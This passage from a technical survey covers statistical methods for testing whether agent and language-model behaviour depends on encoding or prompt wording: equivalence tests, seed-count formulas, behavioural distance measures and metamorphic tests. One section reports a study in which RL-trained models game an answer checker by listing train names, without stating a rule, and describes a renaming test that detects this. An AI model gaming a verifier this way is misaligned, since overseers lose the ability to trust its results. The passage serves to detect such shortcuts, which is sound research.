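With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to use many encodings with few seeds each, but at least two per encoding to estimate the noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) derives a longer formula of the same kind for language models, with separate terms for test questions, prompt wordings and repeated calls. Adding questions does not reduce the variance due to wording. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that ignored this variance became less reliable as the number of questions grew, because they kept narrowing around the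 result for a single wording.

An experiment that ranks algorithms also has to estimate the variance of the interaction between algorithm and encoding, which requires running every algorithm in every encoding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that a condition which shifts all models' scores equally cancels when the models face the same conditions. For example, an encoding that lowers every algorithm's score by ten points doesn't change their order. An encoding can change the order only if it affects some algorithms' scores more than others'.

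### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one isn't evidence of equivalence, because an experiment with few seeds will usually produce a large p-value whether or not there is a difference. Stanton and colleagues compared behavioural profiles with Wilcoxon tests, which could show that encodings matter but not that they don't. With thousands of seeds, a significance test will detect even differences too small to matter.

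An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other, and the experimenter tries to reject it. The margin δ is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and the experimenter chooses it before seeing the data. The standard method, TOST (two one-sided tests), checks separately that the difference is above −δ and that it is below δ. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can claim equivalence within δ. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

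Suppose agents trained in two encodings have mean success rates of 0.62 and 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and 30 seeds each. The standard error of the difference is

0.15 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.039,

and the 90% interval is 0.04 ± 0.065, or about −0.02 to 0.10. It includes zero, and an ordinary test gives p ≈ 0.3, so the data do not establish a difference. With a margin of 0.05, they do not establish equivalence either. The test against −0.05 succeeds (p ≈ 0.01), but the test against 0.05 fails (p ≈ 0.40). Even two identical means would have failed with this much noise, since an interval of ±0.065 does not fit inside a margin of ±0.05.

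Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of seeds per encoding. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, it is

n ≈ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²,

where s is the standard deviation between seeds. With s = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 154 seeds per encoding. Doubling the margin to 0.1 reduces the number to 39. If the encodings truly differ by 0.02, the number for a margin of 0.05 rises to about 310, and if they differ by 0.04 it rises to about 2,800.

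Knopov and Shvai developed the formula after one of Knopov's experiments, with two runs per method, failed to show equivalence. They calculated that such an experiment had about a 3% chance of showing it. They also reanalysed 25 language models of an older type, BERT, each trained at two learning rates. On one test of language understanding, the accuracies differed by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The difference was real, but small enough for the two settings to count as equivalent within a margin of one point. Reports therefore need to give the interval as well as whether the test found equivalence.

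If the interval lies entirely outside the margin, the data show a difference that matters. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two ways of running robot policies, uses this rule and calls a result inconclusive when the interval crosses the margin. With more than two encodings, every pair must pass to support a claim that all of them are equivalent. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any pair fails, but requiring every pair to pass lowers the chance of showing equivalence.

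The formula needs an estimate of s, usually from a small pilot experiment. In tests on 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, Knopov and Shvai found that estimating s from five runs per method usually led to experiments that were too small, which showed equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. A cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the rate to between 78% and 80% but required about 1.5 times as many runs.

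Occasional failed runs can make two encodings look equivalent when they aren't. If 5% of runs in one encoding fail completely, a test with ten seeds will include no failures about 60% of the time. Experimenters should look at the individual scores and count failures separately, but a small number of runs without failures doesn't rule them out.

### Agents with the same score

Comparing only returns can miss a dependence on the encoding, because two agents can earn the same return and behave differently. In the two-by-two grid, for example, the numbering of the actions can determine which of two equally good paths an agent takes, but the return is the same on both.

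Three measures reveal different kinds of difference, once the experimenter has translated all names back into the original encoding:

| Measure | Difference it can reveal | Difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequencies, such as CC or DD | Agents that reach different results with the same average reward | The order of outcomes, such as alternation |
| State visits | Agents that take different paths to the same result | Behaviour in states the agents never reach |
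| Action distributions in chosen states | Differences in states outside the usual path | Differences in states the experimenter did not choose |

The three-cell corridor shows why the last measure is useful. An agent that starts in the middle cell and moves right never visits the left cell. Two such agents have the same outcomes and visits, even if one would move right from the left cell and the other would stay there forever. Their outcomes would differ if an episode started in the left cell. An action measure can also flag harmless differences, such as a preference between two copies of one action, so the experimenter should merge known copies first.

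Action distributions are harder to compare when agents have memory, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, proposes a measure for this case. A probe is a standard series of interactions that gives the agent some information to remember. After each probe p, the experimenter shows the agent the same observation o and records R(a | p, o), the probability of each action a. The distance between two policies π and π′ is

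D = max over p of Σ |R(a | p, o) − R′(a | p, o)|, summing over the actions a.

D ranges from 0 to 2. Two policies are equivalent within ε, relative to the chosen probes, if D is at most ε. Applying the same calculation to one policy's responses after two different probes measures how much the policy uses what it has learned.

Galozy's example is a grid in which one of two goals holds the reward and a detour reveals which. One policy takes the detour and goes to the rewarded goal, so the distance between its responses to the two possible discoveries is 2, the maximum. A shortcut policy ignores the information and always goes to the same goal, so its distance is 0. The shortcut policy earned a high return when that goal held the reward 90% of the time, but its return fell sharply when the odds were reversed, while the other policy's return stayed stable.

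Ordinary training can cause such a loss without noticeably changing the average score. Galozy trained agents with memory on a task with two equally common situations until the distance between their responses to the two exceeded 1.9. Training then continued with one situation occurring 98% of the time. Across ten seeds, the return in the common situation stayed near its maximum, but the distance fell to about 1.4 on average and performance in the rare situation got worse.

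These experiments change the policy or its training data and keep the encoding fixed. The measure extends to two encodings if the experimenter translates the probes, observations and actions before calculating D. The result still depends on the probes, so a distance of zero may only mean that they missed a difference.

Averaging over seeds can also hide differences. In the lever game, self-play agents averaged over many runs have the same action distribution as agents that pick one of the nine equal levers at random every time. Calculating distances between individual runs is therefore better. If the encoding makes no difference, pairs of runs from different encodings should on average be as far apart as pairs from the same encoding. The experimenter can test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the encoding labels among the runs many times, as Han and colleagues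 did with payoff scales.

### Metamorphic tests of language-model agents

Software engineers face a similar problem when they don't know a program's correct output. Metamorphic testing, which dates from the 1990s, lets them change the input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. After a renaming, for instance, the agent should choose the same action under its new name. Gross and colleagues note that violating such a relation proves a fault, but a program can satisfy the relations and still be incorrect.

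Metamorphic tests can compare environments that aren't equivalent. Gross and colleagues give the example of doubling gravity for an agent that lands a spaceship, which should make it use more thrust. A metamorphic test checks for dependence on the encoding only if the agent should behave the same way in both environments, up to translation.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied the method to seven open language models from 2025. They gave each model 19 problems from physics, economics and other subjects in eight versions:

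- the original text
- a paraphrase
- the same facts in a different order
- a longer text with explanations
- a shorter text
- an academic setting, such as an exam
- a business setting
- a version that adds a contrasting scenario or a common misconception

Each answer's score was its similarity to a reference solution, measured using a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers. The researchers called an answer stable if its score changed by less than 0.05.

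| Model | Stable answers | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |

Changing the order of the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.17 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.27, while the academic and business settings had little effect on most models. The contrasting scenario lowered every model's score, by 0.09 to 0.45. However, it adds potentially misleading content, so it tests resistance to distraction rather than invariance. The researchers describe it as a control.

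de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust. Their results support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on both measures, and the two measures disagree about Hermes.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. Each model answered each version only once, with random sampling, so some answers would have changed even if the prompts had been identical. Running each version several times would give the within-version variance that the earlier formula requires. The similarity score is also a weakness, because it can be high for a solution with one wrong digit and low for a correct solution in an unusual style. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem for agents that act by comparing final states, such as a booked meeting, instead of texts. It treats two descriptions of a task as equivalent if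 they should lead to the same final state.

### Isomorphic perturbation tests

Renaming can also show whether a model solved a task or only satisfied the program that checks its answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checking program accepted any answer that sorted the listed trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule.

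The researchers' test gives every train and car a new, unique name, leaves properties such as colour unchanged, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed trains. An answer that states a real rule still works, but one that lists names fails because those names no longer exist. The model does not answer again, so random sampling cannot affect the comparison and the test takes almost no extra computation.

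Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 gave four answers that passed only with the original names, and GPT-5 Nano gave 368. On the 250 hardest tasks, about 77% of GPT-5 Nano's answers would have passed the simple checker, but only 3% still passed after the renaming. Some answers made the list look like a rule about which train contains which named car.

Helff and colleagues found such answers only in models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, though they had to presume how the closed models were trained. Two of the three OLMo models trained this way gave none, so the method does not always lead to shortcuts. To test the cause, they trained two copies of a small OLMo model that differed only in the checker that set the reward. With the simple checker, the reward for the original names rose above the reward for the renamed ones about halfway through training,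 and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With a checker that renamed the objects, the gap stayed near zero. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result shows that a test for invariance can also serve as a training signal.

The test detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full list of properties, and this answer would still hold after any renaming, even though it isn't a general rule. Detecting this shortcut would require testing the answer on new trains.

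### Cost

Training 154 agents in each of two encodings takes 308 runs, which is easy for tabular learners but usually infeasible for large networks. Widening the margin is the most effective way to reduce the number of runs, which is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, but it also weakens the claim.

For simple learners, one pair of runs can replace hundreds. The experimenter translates the random draws along with the names, so a draw that selects "left" in one encoding selects the new name for "left" in the other. If a tabular Q-learner meets the three conditions for equivariance, the two tables match after every step, and the experimenter can trace the first mismatch to the code that depends on the labels. When the rewards are scaled instead, an epsilon-greedy learner whose Q-values start at zero needs only the same seed in both runs. Scaling by 2 is better than scaling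 by 10, because computers store numbers in binary and can normally double them without rounding. Neural networks would also need matching starting weights, and small rounding differences could still grow during training.

Tests of finished agents need no new training, but the number of combinations of wordings, models and repetitions grows quickly. Messing recommends a small pilot to find which factor causes most of the variance. In a safety benchmark where language models judged the answers, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions required 120 times as many judgments as the original design and reduced the error only about 5% more. Wording sometimes has little effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to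 85.3% across four wordings.

### Average or worst encoding

The average over encodings is the right summary if users will encounter encodings at random and can tolerate occasional failures. But it can hide a total failure, since an agent that always succeeds in nine encodings and never in the tenth averages 90%. The worst result matters more if one failure could do serious harm or if an opponent can choose the encoding. Publishing only the best result lets a developer game the evaluation by trying many configurations and reporting the most flattering one. Messing estimates that averaging over configurations narrows the range for such gaming by roughly 43%.

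The worst result across encodings is harder to estimate than the average. Suppose an algorithm has a true success rate of 0.60 in all ten encodings, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds and 30 seeds per encoding. The lowest of the ten averages will typically be about 0.56 by chance alone, and lower still with more encodings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows how large this effect can be even without re-encoding. In 60,000 runs of language-model agents, scores were up to 24.9 percentage points higher when a task counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded than when all of them had to succeed.

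The experimenter should use one set of seeds to find the worst encoding and a fresh set to measure its score. The experimenter should also report how many encodings the search covered, since the worst of five is not comparable to the worst of five hundred.
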